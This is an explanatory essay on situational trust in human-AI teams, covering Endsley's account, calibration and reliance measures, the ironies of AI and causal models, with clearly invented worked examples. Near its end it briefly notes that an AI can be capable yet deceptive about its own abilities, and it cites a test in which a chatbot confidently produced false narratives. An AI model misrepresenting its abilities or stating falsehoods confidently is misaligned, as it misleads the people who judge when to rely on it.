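# Situational trust in human-AI teams: judging when to rely on an AI that may reason poorly about causes

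## Trust, reliance and situation awareness: the basic concepts

Situational trust is a person's judgement of how far they can rely on an AI system for one task in one situation. Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of events while operating complex machines, uses the term in this sense. General trust is a person's overall opinion of a system. Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from older research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories.

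On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft Super King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Garmin's emergency system, Autoland, switched itself on, took control, picked an airport and announced the landing to air traffic control. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the plane's operator as saying that the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to resume manual control. The operator's chief executive explained in a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, that they decided to leave the system engaged. The plane landed safely near Denver. Autoland is conventional automation and did not learn its behaviour from data, but the pilots faced the same choice as anyone given an AI's output, whether to accept it now or do the job themselves.

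To choose well they needed more than a good opinion of Garmin. Had the fault that emptied the cabin of air also damaged anything that Autoland depends on? The system picked its runway by distance and length, according to BNT News, so was there something else about that afternoon that ought to have counted? And how well could they fly the aircraft themselves, in masks, after a sudden loss of pressure? A track record would have been little help. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports a single recorded real-world activation as of October 2026, and this was it. (A system that failed half the time would pass one test half the time.)

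### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Much of the field has adopted this definition. An agent can be a person or a machine that acts on the world on someone's behalf. The two pilots had the goal of landing safely. They could not be sure of achieving it, and they were vulnerable because they would be on board if Autoland made a mistake. Someone following the flight on a screen at home might admire the system or doubt it, but this definition of trust would hardly apply to them, because none of their own goals depended on the landing.

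Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as putting oneself in another's hands. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is the behaviour of following an AI's advice or leaving a task to it.

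Reliance depends on circumstances as well as trust. A pilot may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because of a shortage of oxygen. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. In a study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See describe, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

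*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a literature that still confuses appropriate trust with appropriate reliance and has no single definition of appropriate trust. The confusion goes back to at least 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke treated calibration as a relation between users' reliance and a system's reliability, while Lee and Moray treated it as the match between trust and capability. Bauhs and Cooke's results show why the distinction matters. Information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. An experimenter who recorded only whether people followed the advice would have concluded that the information did almost nothing.

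Recent work on AI keeps the order of steps used in earlier models. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes that people perceive cues about a system, form a picture of how it works, develop attitudes towards it and then act. In this model, trust is only one of the attitudes that influence what they do.

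### Why the aim is calibrated trust

Designers cannot simply aim for more trust, because people can rely on automation too much as well as too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They used a third term, abuse, for automating a function without due regard for the people who have to work with the result. Abuse by designers and managers can encourage both misuse and disuse. Lee and See give examples of these two failures. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits.

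Disuse can be a reasonable response to false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley say commonly cause it. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose that a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on one in 100 of the healthy flights. Over 1,000 flights it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm will be right most of the time but will miss the real fault.

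Raising trust in general would reduce disuse but increase misuse. The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Neither reliably corrects itself. People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they see little of what it can do. People who trust it highly may check it less often, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

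Calibration does not guarantee good results. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report for the US National Academies, cites conflicting findings on whether it improves performance. This is partly because a person and a machine may do well and badly on the same cases. Knowing when the machine will be wrong is then of little use, since the person has no better answer. It can also make sense to rely on an AI that does a task worse than the person would, if this frees the person for something more important.

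### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches a system's capability. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or to a particular moment and its circumstances (temporal specificity).

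An invented example shows how much these can differ. A landing aid gives the right recommendation 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% of the time in fog, and pilots encounter the two conditions equally often. Three pilots say how often they expect it to be right.

| | Clear weather | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid's actual accuracy | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Pilot A's expectation | 80% | 80% | 80% |
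| Pilot B's expectation | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Pilot C's expectation | 95% | 65% | 80% |

All three pilots' trust exactly matches the aid's average capability, so their general trust is well calibrated. But pilot A's trust has no temporal specificity and is wrong in every weather condition. Pilot B knows that the aid is less capable in fog but lowers trust by only 4 points when capability falls by 30, which is poor resolution. Only pilot C meets the requirements of situational trust. A survey of overall trust could not distinguish the three pilots.

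People seem capable of functional specificity, at least in simple plants. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Trust is slower to follow changes over time. Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation could describe how trust changes after a fault, and their time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. In the simplest equation of this type, trust *T* moves towards capability *C* at a rate proportional to the gap between them, d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*)/*τ*, where a larger time constant *τ* means that trust adjusts more slowly. If pilot C's trust is 95% as the aircraft enters fog and adjusts in this way with a time constant of ten minutes, it will still be about 76% ten minutes later, compared with a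 true figure of 65%. The aircraft may have landed by then.

A shorter time constant would help only to a limited extent, because this kind of trust changes only after the person has seen errors. A pilot entering fog should lower their trust before the first bad recommendation, which requires noticing the fog and knowing how it affects the aid. Lee and See argue more generally that appropriate trust depends on understanding how context affects what the automation can do.

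### Situation awareness and mental models

Noticing the fog and understanding its consequences are both part of situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) presents a theory of situation awareness for people making decisions as conditions change. It defines three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

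Suppose a decision aid recommends a runway to a pilot while a weather front is nearing the airport. At the first level, the pilot sees the recommendation, the forty-minute-old wind report behind it, and cloud building to the west. At the second, the pilot understands that the front has probably reached the airfield since the report and made its wind data out of date. At the third, the pilot projects that in ten minutes the wind will be behind the aircraft, which will then need more runway than is available. A pilot who reaches the third level has good reason to reject this recommendation and need not trust the aid any less in general.

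Situation awareness thus has to include awareness of the AI. According to the National Academies, people working with an AI need, among other things, an accurate understanding of how reliable it is in a given situation. They also cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, though that count alone does not show how many other studies found no such link.

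Attention and working memory limit situation awareness, as Endsley stressed, and trust affects where attention goes. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with other tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, whereas people whose only task was to monitor it caught almost all of them. The result held for experienced pilots and for rare faults. High trust may lead to lax monitoring, which leaves that trust intact, or people may sensibly give little attention to a machine that seldom fails. Both explanations could be true, and either way the person is likely to be looking elsewhere when the situation changes.

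The pilot understood why the wind report's age mattered because they knew that the aid bases its runway recommendation on that report. This knowledge is part of a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. A mental model is fairly stable, while the situation awareness it supports changes from minute to minute. The second and third levels of situation awareness, comprehension and projection, depend on this model. Without it, the pilot could have seen that the report was forty minutes old but not understood what that meant for the recommendation.

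A mental model can contain several kinds of information. Lee and See distinguish information about performance (what the system does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The Autoland pilots had almost no information about real-world performance, so they had to rely mostly on process and purpose. For an AI trained on data, knowledge of the process would include whether the system has anything like a causal model, a representation of what causes what.

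Researchers often call a person and an AI working together a human-AI team. In the fuller sense of the term, the AI is a teammate and not just a tool. A National Academies committee describes an expectation that such an AI will collaborate actively, anticipate people's needs, provide back-up and share its status. The term is disputed. It suggests shared goals, an assumption that the committee says needs examining, particularly where circumstances change fast or an adversary is at work. People still have to judge when to rely on the AI, whether they call it a teammate or a tool.

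### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly have to ask people about it, but they can count instances of reliance. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong advice that a person follows, and under-reliance is the share of its right advice that the person rejects. These rates measure misuse and disuse. The following table, again invented, covers 100 decisions in which an AI recommends one of two options.

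| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and under-reliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly, so the person corrects eight of the AI's errors but introduces eight new ones. The person therefore makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions, the same number the AI would have made alone.

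The person's judgement still has some value. Someone who followed 84% of the advice at random would show over-reliance of about 84% and under-reliance of about 16%, and this person does better on both. The comparison is useful because a change in general trust tends to move the two measures in opposite directions. If a training course made the person more willing to accept any advice, they might follow 78 of the 80 right recommendations and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. Under-reliance would fall to 2.5%, which might look like success, but over-reliance would rise to 85%.

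Correct decisions have risen by only one, from 80 to 81 (78 right recommendations followed plus 3 wrong ones rejected). The person follows six more right recommendations but also five more wrong ones, which is a worse result overall if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. Someone who had become better at telling good advice from bad would lower one measure without raising the other, or lower both.

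The measures need careful interpretation. An accurate AI gives little wrong advice, so over-reliance is calculated from few cases. In the table of 100 decisions, each wrong recommendation accounts for five percentage points of over-reliance, while each right one accounts for only 1.25 points of under-reliance. A person who would have chosen the same option unaided also counts as having followed the advice, unless the experimenter asked for their own answer first. Both measures also depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person could not know when deciding. A pilot who accepts a recommendation in clear weather from an aid that is right 95% of the time has acted reasonably, even if that recommendation turns out to be wrong.

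## Endsley's account of situational trust

In June 2015, when Endsley was Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, her office published *Autonomous Horizons*, a plan for bringing more autonomous software into the service's aircraft, satellites and command posts. Its section "Informed, Situational Trust in Autonomy" is barely a page long but contains the core of the account she developed over the next eight years.

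### The definition and its factors

On Endsley's account, airmen have to work out how much to trust a system to do its tasks. Their trust should depend on how reliable the system is overall, and also on "a situationally determined assessment of how well it performs particular tasks in particular situations". In the report, informed trust means an accurate assessment of when to use the system, how far to use it and when to step in. A judgement about how well a system performs in a particular situation is situational even if it is wrong, but it is informed only if it is accurate. For example, a pilot who feels sure that a landing aid copes well with fog has made a situational judgement, but not an informed one if the aid's accuracy drops to 65% in fog.

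Endsley's office gave no rule for combining overall reliability with the assessment of the situation. A reasonable rule is to start from the overall figure and move away from it as one learns more about the case. A pilot who knows nothing about the weather should expect the landing aid in the earlier example to be right 80% of the time, but one who can see fog should expect 65% and disregard the overall figure. On this reading, people rely on general trust when they cannot tell what kind of situation they are in.

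The report sorts the influences on trust into three groups:

- System factors are the system's validity and reliability, the person's own estimate of that reliability, how recently it failed, how understandable and predictable it is, and its timeliness and integrity.
- Individual factors are how well people think they could do the task themselves, their general willingness to trust, and other personal characteristics.
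- Situational factors are time pressure, workload, the effort required, and other tasks competing for attention.

None of the situational factors concerns how well the system will perform. A heavy workload does not make a landing aid more accurate in fog, though it may be a good reason to use one. So within one page, "situational" refers first to the AI's ability in the current circumstances, in the definition, and then to pressures on the person, in the list. The US Air Force report separates these meanings more clearly in a later passage on when an airman will hand over a task. There, trust that the system can do the task in the current situation is one of five considerations. The others are whether the airman can check its performance as it works, how bad a failure would be and whether its effects can be limited, whether the job needs something only the machine offers, such as speed, and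 how easy the system is to work with.

The section on trust cites nine earlier works and reports no new experiment. It describes what airmen will need, and it came from an office that advised the Air Force but did not set its policy.

It also predicts a change in what people will be trusting. In the past, airmen decided separately whether to trust information, teammates and tools. They judged information by its source, its age, the reliability of the sensor and whether anything else confirmed it. An autonomous system may be the source of the information, the software that interprets it and acts on it, and the airman's partner, all at once.

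A pilot who reads the forty-minute-old wind report directly can see its age and discount it, while still trusting the aid that uses it. But if one system gathers the wind data, weighs them, chooses a runway and announces the choice, the pilot receives a single recommendation. A pilot who doubts that recommendation may be unable to tell whether the problem is in the data or the reasoning.

### Two other uses of the term

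In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, and learned trust comes from what they know of a system and their experience with it. Situational trust depends on context, such as workload, perceived risk, or the person's mood and self-confidence at the time.

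This layer resembles the Air Force's list of situational factors more than its definition of situational trust. Suppose a pilot accepts more of the landing aid's recommendations late at night, when tired, than in the morning. For Hoff and Bashir, this is a change in situational trust. But if the weather is the same, the aid works equally well at both times, so an accurate judgement in Endsley's sense would not change. In Hoff and Bashir's scheme, a pilot who trusts the aid less in fog because they know its weakness would be drawing mainly on learned trust. An experiment in which "situational trust" varies with workload therefore cannot show how well people make the judgement that Endsley describes.

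The computer scientist Stephen Marsh had used the term in his doctoral thesis of 1994, which was about artificial agents deciding whether to cooperate with one another. He gave a formula for it:

*T*(*y*, *α*) = *U*(*α*) × *I*(*α*) × *T̂*(*y*)

Here *T*(*y*, *α*) is an agent's trust in another agent *y* in situation *α*. *U*(*α*) is what the agent stands to gain from the situation, *I*(*α*) is how important the situation is to the agent, and *T̂*(*y*) is its general trust in *y*. If general trust is 0.8 and utility and importance are both 0.5, situational trust is 0.2. If importance rises to 1, situational trust doubles to 0.4, even though *y* is no better at the task. Marsh uses perceived competence and risk in a separate step, to calculate a threshold that situational trust must pass before the agent cooperates. In Endsley's account, situational trust is a judgement only of competence in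 the situation, and the importance of the task affects whether to act on that judgement.

### What an accurate judgement is worth

An invented example shows how much a person could gain from situational trust in Endsley's sense, and how easily they could lose that gain. An AI and a person can both make a certain kind of decision, and the person chooses case by case whether to rely on the AI or take over. In the 90% of cases that are ordinary, the AI is right 96% of the time and the person 85%. In the 10% that are unusual, the AI is right 46% of the time and the person 80%.

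| What the person does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never relies on the AI | 84.5% |
| Always relies on the AI | 91.0% |
| Takes over in every unusual case and no ordinary ones | 94.4% |
| Takes over in half of the unusual cases and no ordinary ones | 92.7% |
| Takes over in half of the unusual cases and 20% of ordinary ones | 90.7% |

A person with perfect situational trust scores 3.4 points higher than one who always relies on the AI. Someone who misses half of the unusual cases still keeps half of that gain. But if they also become suspicious in a fifth of ordinary cases, they do slightly worse than a person who always relies on the AI. They take over from the AI in 23 of every 100 cases, and only five of those are unusual.

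Let *h* be the share of unusual cases in which the person takes over, and *f* the share of ordinary cases in which they do. If the cases they pick are typical of their group, the percentage of correct decisions is

91.0 + 3.4*h* − 9.9*f*

The 3.4 is the person's 34-point advantage in unusual cases multiplied by the 10% of cases that are unusual. The 9.9 is their 11-point disadvantage in ordinary cases multiplied by the other 90%. A person who catches half of the unusual cases does better than constant reliance on the AI only if they take over in fewer than about 17% of ordinary cases.

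The standard becomes stricter as unusual cases become rarer. If unusual cases made up 2% of the total, a person who caught half of them would have to take over in no more than about 3% of ordinary cases to meet the standard. Telling people to be more sceptical would not help, because general scepticism raises *h* and *f* together.

Counting correct decisions treats all errors as equally harmful, which they may not be. Suppose an error in an unusual case does three times as much harm as an error in an ordinary one. Always relying on the AI then causes 19.8 units of harm per 100 cases, while the decisions of the suspicious person in the last row of the table cause 16.7. That person now does better than constant reliance, even though their ability to tell the cases apart hasn't improved. Whether imperfect situational trust is worth acting on therefore depends on the stakes as well as on its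 accuracy.

### The oversight model and the automation conundrum

Endsley (2018) states in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, a set of slides for a talk, that "Informed Trust Requires SA" (situation awareness). People have to ask how much confidence they have in the system, both in general and in the current situation. They also have to ask whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the range of conditions its programmers intended, and whether its actions will meet their own goals. For the landing aid, the pilot has to ask whether it has a fault, how old the wind report is, whether the fog is within the intended range of conditions, and whether the aid is minimising delay when the pilot would rather have a longer runway. The pilot cannot answer any of these questions for a particular landing from the aid's good track record.

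The slides summarise the human-autonomy system oversight model, which Endsley had published the year before. It brings together research on situation awareness, monitoring, trust and automation design. Trust matters in the model partly because people who trust a system tend to monitor it less.

The model is meant to address what Endsley calls the automation conundrum. As automation takes on more work and becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. The added work can be more functions, longer periods, longer sequences of tasks or a larger part in the decision. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop, and people in this state are slow to notice a problem and then slow to diagnose it. The US Air Force report gives several causes, including interfaces that offer little feedback,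 vigilance that can decline after as little as 30 minutes, and the change from doing a task to passively watching it.

The conundrum implies that making a system more reliable also makes situational trust harder to judge. People develop high general trust in a reliable system and sensibly turn to other work, which leaves them badly placed to notice the rare case in which they should not trust it. Rarer failures also leave less room for false suspicion, as the arithmetic above shows.

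People can still be better off with the better system. In the example with 2% unusual cases, someone who always relies on the AI is right 95.0% of the time, compared with the 94.4% they could reach with perfect judgement when unusual cases were five times as common. Making an AI more robust can therefore help more than making its users better at judging it. The gain is less reassuring where the remaining failures are disastrous. Chris Wickens, a researcher on attention and automation, has described a "lumberjack effect" in which automation improves routine performance but makes the outcome worse when something unusual goes wrong.

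Endsley's remedy, recommended by her office in 2015, was to use the lowest level of automation that would meet a mission's goals. Her office preferred systems that gather information or carry out routine tasks over systems that generate options and choose between them. People who still have a decision to make are more likely to know what is going on. This approach gives up some of the benefit of automation, and it offers less help with an AI whose whole purpose is to recommend decisions.

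### The five ironies of AI

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, on how automation can make the human part of a job harder and more important. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argued that her warnings still hold and that AI based on machine learning adds five more:

1. AI is still not very intelligent.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people can understand it.
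3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
4. The more intelligent it is, the more obscure it is, and the less people can tell what its limits and biases are and when to use it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the less people can tell how far to trust it.

The fourth irony is closest to the 2015 definition, since the point of situational trust is knowing when to use an AI. Endsley counts any use of an AI outside its training conditions as bias. These limits are hard to see in machine learning systems. Developers may not know which features of a situation their system depends on, and users, who are usually not the developers, know even less. The AI also affects the judgement of the person who is supposed to catch its errors. People tend to start from its recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree, so their opinion is not independent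 of it.

A person's mental model of a learning system can also go out of date. A pilot might learn from experience that an aid is poor in fog, then fly with a version that has improved in fog but become worse in crosswinds. The Air Force report described this risk in 2015, along with the possibility that two copies of a system could learn different things and behave differently. Freezing the software after training would keep it consistent, but it might then fail to adapt when the world changed.

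People can compensate for an unreliable system by watching it more closely when it is likely to struggle. But they have to know when their own grasp of events is poor, and often they do not. A pilot who has missed a change in the weather, for example, is unlikely to feel uninformed. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between objective measures of situation awareness and people's own ratings of it.

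Fluent language removes cues that people normally use to decide how much confidence to place in information, including its source, its age, and signs of conflict or noise in the data. Endsley illustrates this with a test from early 2023 in which researchers asked ChatGPT 100 questions on known misinformation topics, and it produced false narratives for 80% of the topics. The researchers chose topics that were likely to draw false answers, so the figure does not estimate how often the chatbot misled people in ordinary use, and Endsley expected such systems to improve. She was more concerned that they present correct and false answers in the same confident prose.

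Four of the five ironies take the form "the more, the less", but there is less evidence for that relationship than for the difficulties themselves. Studies showing that people misunderstand AI do not show that they misunderstand it more as it becomes more capable. Endsley is cautious in places, writing only that "it can be argued" that the problem of compensating is worse with AI than with older automation. A more capable system might also become better at recognising and reporting its own limits, which would weaken some of the ironies.

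In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley said more bluntly that people place far too much trust in the technology and that "we're a long way from being able to trust AI" where safety is critical. These statements about general trust may be good advice for a manager deciding whether to buy a system, but an operator could not use them to decide which of its outputs to accept.

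### Where causal models come in

Endsley cites *The Book of Why* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, in her discussion of the first irony. She takes from it the claim that AI based on machine learning lacks the model of causation it would need to predict future events, simulate possible actions and generalise properly to new situations. She calls this a serious limitation on AI's performance because making a decision involves projecting what is likely to happen. The passage is about the machine's intelligence and does not mention trust.

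Two other passages in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* come closer to a link. In one, Endsley cites a 2021 study by Shin as showing that an understanding of causality is critical for appropriate trust. Her next sentence is about an AI telling users why it makes a recommendation, so she means the user's understanding of the AI, not the AI's understanding of the world. In the other, she writes that biases come largely from training sets that do not generalise or from "non-causal patterns" in them, and that users need to see the resulting limits. A National Academies report also calls for AI with causal models to support projection, but as part of the AI's own picture of a situation.

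The claim that missing causal models make situational trust difficult is therefore an inference from Endsley's work. She supplies most of its premises: an AI without a causal model may generalise badly to new situations, people have to judge how well the AI will do in their current situation, and the patterns behind its answers are hidden from them. If all three are true, people have to make that judgement without an important piece of information. The inference also depends on whether the AI in question lacks a causal model. Endsley was describing the systems of 2023. If Pearl and Mackenzie's claim turned out to be wrong about later systems, her argument about trust would still hold, because an AI can be unreliable outside its training for other reasons.

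### What an AI would have to show

Since people can seldom work out an AI's limits for themselves, Endsley wants the system to display them. The Air Force report already asked for an interface that showed a system's goals and assumptions, its current and projected actions, and how much confidence to place in its data and algorithms. By 2023 her list had become longer. An AI should show:

- the information it perceives, how it interprets that information, and what it projects will happen
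- its current state or mode, its goals, and the functions it has at present
- how well it is performing its tasks now
- its ability to perform them in the current situation and in upcoming ones
- what it is going to do next
- the source and reliability of its information, and its confidence in its assessments.

She groups these needs by whether they concern the task and the world, the AI itself, or the coordination of work between the AI and the person. The need most directly related to situational trust is a display of the AI's ability in current and upcoming situations. Neither a track record nor a single confidence score would meet it. The National Academies describe a scheme by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether a chosen action will have the desired result. In the runway example, the aid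 could correctly report 95% confidence in which runway suited the wind in its records, even if those records were forty minutes old.

To show how well it will perform in a situation, an AI must detect fog, or any other condition its training did not cover, and estimate how that condition affects its accuracy. The designer therefore has to build into the AI a version of the judgement that the person found too hard. The National Academies identify systems that lack the self-awareness to detect their own limits as a problem that needs research. Endsley lists work on such self-awareness among future improvements. She also asks developers to find and document limits in advance, which helps with conditions they thought of. Otherwise, a display could do harm by reporting high ability when the AI has failed to detect that conditions are unusual.

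Researchers also disagree about when to give people this information. Endsley favours showing it in real time, because an operator's mental model of a learning system may be out of date, and because someone deciding under pressure has no time to study an explanation. Others, including the human-factors researcher Chris Miller, think that operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI as it works, and that they will have to rely on training, briefings and debriefings instead. This can be tested, and the answer may depend on how much time the person has, which might be ten minutes for a pilot about to land or an afternoon for a planner.

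Training can be combined with a display. The US Air Force report recommends that airmen practise with a system both inside and outside the conditions it was designed for, so that they learn its limits and which behaviours suggest it is approaching them. An operator with that experience has some chance of noticing trouble that the display does not show.

### The relational view

Erin Chiou proposed a different approach in 2021 with John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review of trust in automation. They treat trust as developing through repeated interactions between a person and an automated agent, in an environment that gives each of them goals. They analyse an encounter by setting out each side's choices and how each side's result depends on what the other does, usually in a two-by-two table. In some encounters the parties want the same thing and only have to coordinate, while in others one of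 them has to give something up.

This 2021 paper, which the National Academies quote, is the source of the point that calibration is of little use when a person and a machine fail on the same cases. That point directly challenges the value of situational trust. Suppose that, in the example above, the person's accuracy in unusual cases were 46%, the same as the AI's, and both failed on the same cases. Even if they spotted every unusual case and took over, 91.0% of decisions would be correct, the same as if they had always relied on the AI.

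The argument is correct when the only choice is between the AI and the person, but there are often other options. A pilot who knows they can't rely on either the aid or their own eyes in fog can wait for it to clear or divert to another airport. A commander can narrow the area in which a system operates, which the Air Force report mentions as a way to limit risk. Knowing that the AI is likely to fail is then useful even if the person is likely to fail too. The argument does show that people need to compare their situational trust in the AI with their own ability in that situation. In 2015, Endsley's office included people's judgment of their own ability among the individual factors, but didn't ask how accurate that judgment was likely to be.

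According to the National Academies, people may distrust an AI that performs well because it acts on a wider range of information than they can see and pursues different goals. For example, a system might tell a squadron leader to keep two aircraft on the ground because a unit elsewhere will need them in an hour. The system may be doing its task very well, but the squadron leader still has reason to hesitate, and an accurate estimate of the system's competence would not resolve the conflict over goals.

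Endsley's account does allow for mismatched goals. Her questions for the operator include whether the system's actions will meet the operator's goals, and the Air Force report gives the example of a pilot who wants to abandon a landing while the automation is trying to complete it. But she treats such a mismatch mainly as information that both sides should share. On the relational view, the parties may have the same information and still need to negotiate.

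In a later paper, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that informing people or calibrating their trust will not be enough for long-term success. They want machines to have "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully as situations vary. They accept that operators need the right information at the right time, so the two views agree that this is necessary but disagree about what is sufficient. They also acknowledge the criticism that the relational view has been hard to test. In response, they propose a rubric for scoring a machine's responsivity, with five criteria drawn up from 15 items. At the time of writing, they were still checking the rubric against the literature and had not yet tested it with people.

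Endsley's account is more useful than the relational view for a person deciding whether to accept one recommendation, and researchers can score that person's judgment against what the AI got right. The relational view is more useful when people work with the same system for months and its goals can diverge from theirs.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers reject the idea of trusting AI altogether. As Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, these philosophers hold that genuine trust requires a trusted party who can act out of goodwill or respond to a commitment. When a friend fails to turn up, for example, we can feel let down by the friend, not just mistaken about whether they would come. On their view, an AI has no such motives, so people can rely on it as they rely on a chair, but one philosopher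 calls it "conceptual nonsense" to speak of trusting it. Some add that speaking of trust in AI is dangerous.

Everett and colleagues reply that whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust is a separate question from whether people treat it as though it could. The evidence suggests that they do. In one preprint, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. Since this finding is about how people think and speak, a philosopher could accept it and answer that the participants were making the mistake at issue.

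A simpler defence of Endsley's account is that it does not need the richer meaning of "trust". Her definition concerns how well a system performs a task in a situation, and involves no assumption about the system's motives. Someone who objects to the word "trust" could replace "situational trust" with "judgement of reliability in this situation" throughout without changing the result of the accuracy example. But the replacement would have to keep the judgement separate from the behaviour. Philosophers who say that people merely rely on machines often count the expectation that the machine will work as part of reliance, whereas Lee and See use "reliance" only for the act of using it.

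The warning about danger is harder to dismiss. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which includes the impression that the system is sincere. A chatbot's friendly manner may create that impression, and someone who takes it as a sign of accuracy will trust the AI more for a reason unrelated to how well it can do the task. The philosophers and the engineers agree on this point. The US Air Force report advised designers to avoid systems that look too human, and warned that "a glib conversational interface" could lead people to credit a machine with abilities it does not have.

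Moral trust also matters to Endsley's list of what an AI should show, because the list assumes that what the AI displays about its own abilities is honest. Everett and colleagues point out that a system can be highly capable and still deceptive, so a person judging the AI by that display cannot treat competence at the task as evidence of honesty.

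## Why a system without a causal model is reliable in some situations and not in others

Even if Endsley is right that machine learning systems lack a causal model, they can be accurate for years as long as the conditions that produced their training data persist. Their users need to know which changes in those conditions matter, and that requires thinking about causes.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

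Pearl divides questions about the world into three levels. Association is about which things tend to occur together, and observation alone can answer questions at this level. Intervention is about what will happen if someone acts. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

A pilot who sees a windsock standing straight out can infer that the wind is strong, but propping the sock up with a pole will not make the wind blow. In Pearl's notation, P(strong wind | sock straight) is the probability of strong wind when the sock happens to be straight, and it is high. P(strong wind | do(sock straight)) is the probability when someone makes the sock straight, and it equals the overall probability of strong wind.

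Richens and Everitt (2024) formalize the difference between a causal model and a model of associations in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The intervention do(X = x) fixes X at the value x, whatever would normally have determined it, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A causal model contains enough information to work out the result of every such intervention. A model of associations does not, and more data of the same kind seldom help because, by the causal hierarchy theorem, observations are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

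### Asthma and pneumonia

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in which researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that hospital capacity was limited, so risk estimates mattered for deciding whom to admit and whom to treat as an outpatient. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

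The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they suggested that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get care sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk and admit them immediately, perhaps to intensive care.

Invented figures show what could go wrong. Suppose a hospital has 100 intensive-care beds and sees 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma. Doctors have always sent the patients with asthma to intensive care and the others to an ordinary ward. A quarter of the patients with asthma would die if they were sent to the ward instead.

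| | Asthma (100 patients) | No asthma (900 patients) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the records | 5 (5%) | 90 (10%) | 95 |
| Deaths the model predicts | 5 (5%) | 90 (10%) | 95 |
| Deaths if the model allocates the beds | 25 (25%) | at least 80 | at least 105 |

The predictions fit the records perfectly. But if the hospital now gives its intensive care beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk, all 100 beds go to people without asthma, and 25 patients with asthma die instead of 5. About ten of the people who get the beds would have died on the ward. Even if intensive care saves all of them, the hospital has about ten more deaths than before.

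The model estimated P(death | asthma), the death rate among patients with asthma, which is 5%, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(ward)), the death rate if those patients were sent to the ward, which is 25%. Every patient with asthma in the records received intensive care, so the second figure could not have been learned even from a million more such records.

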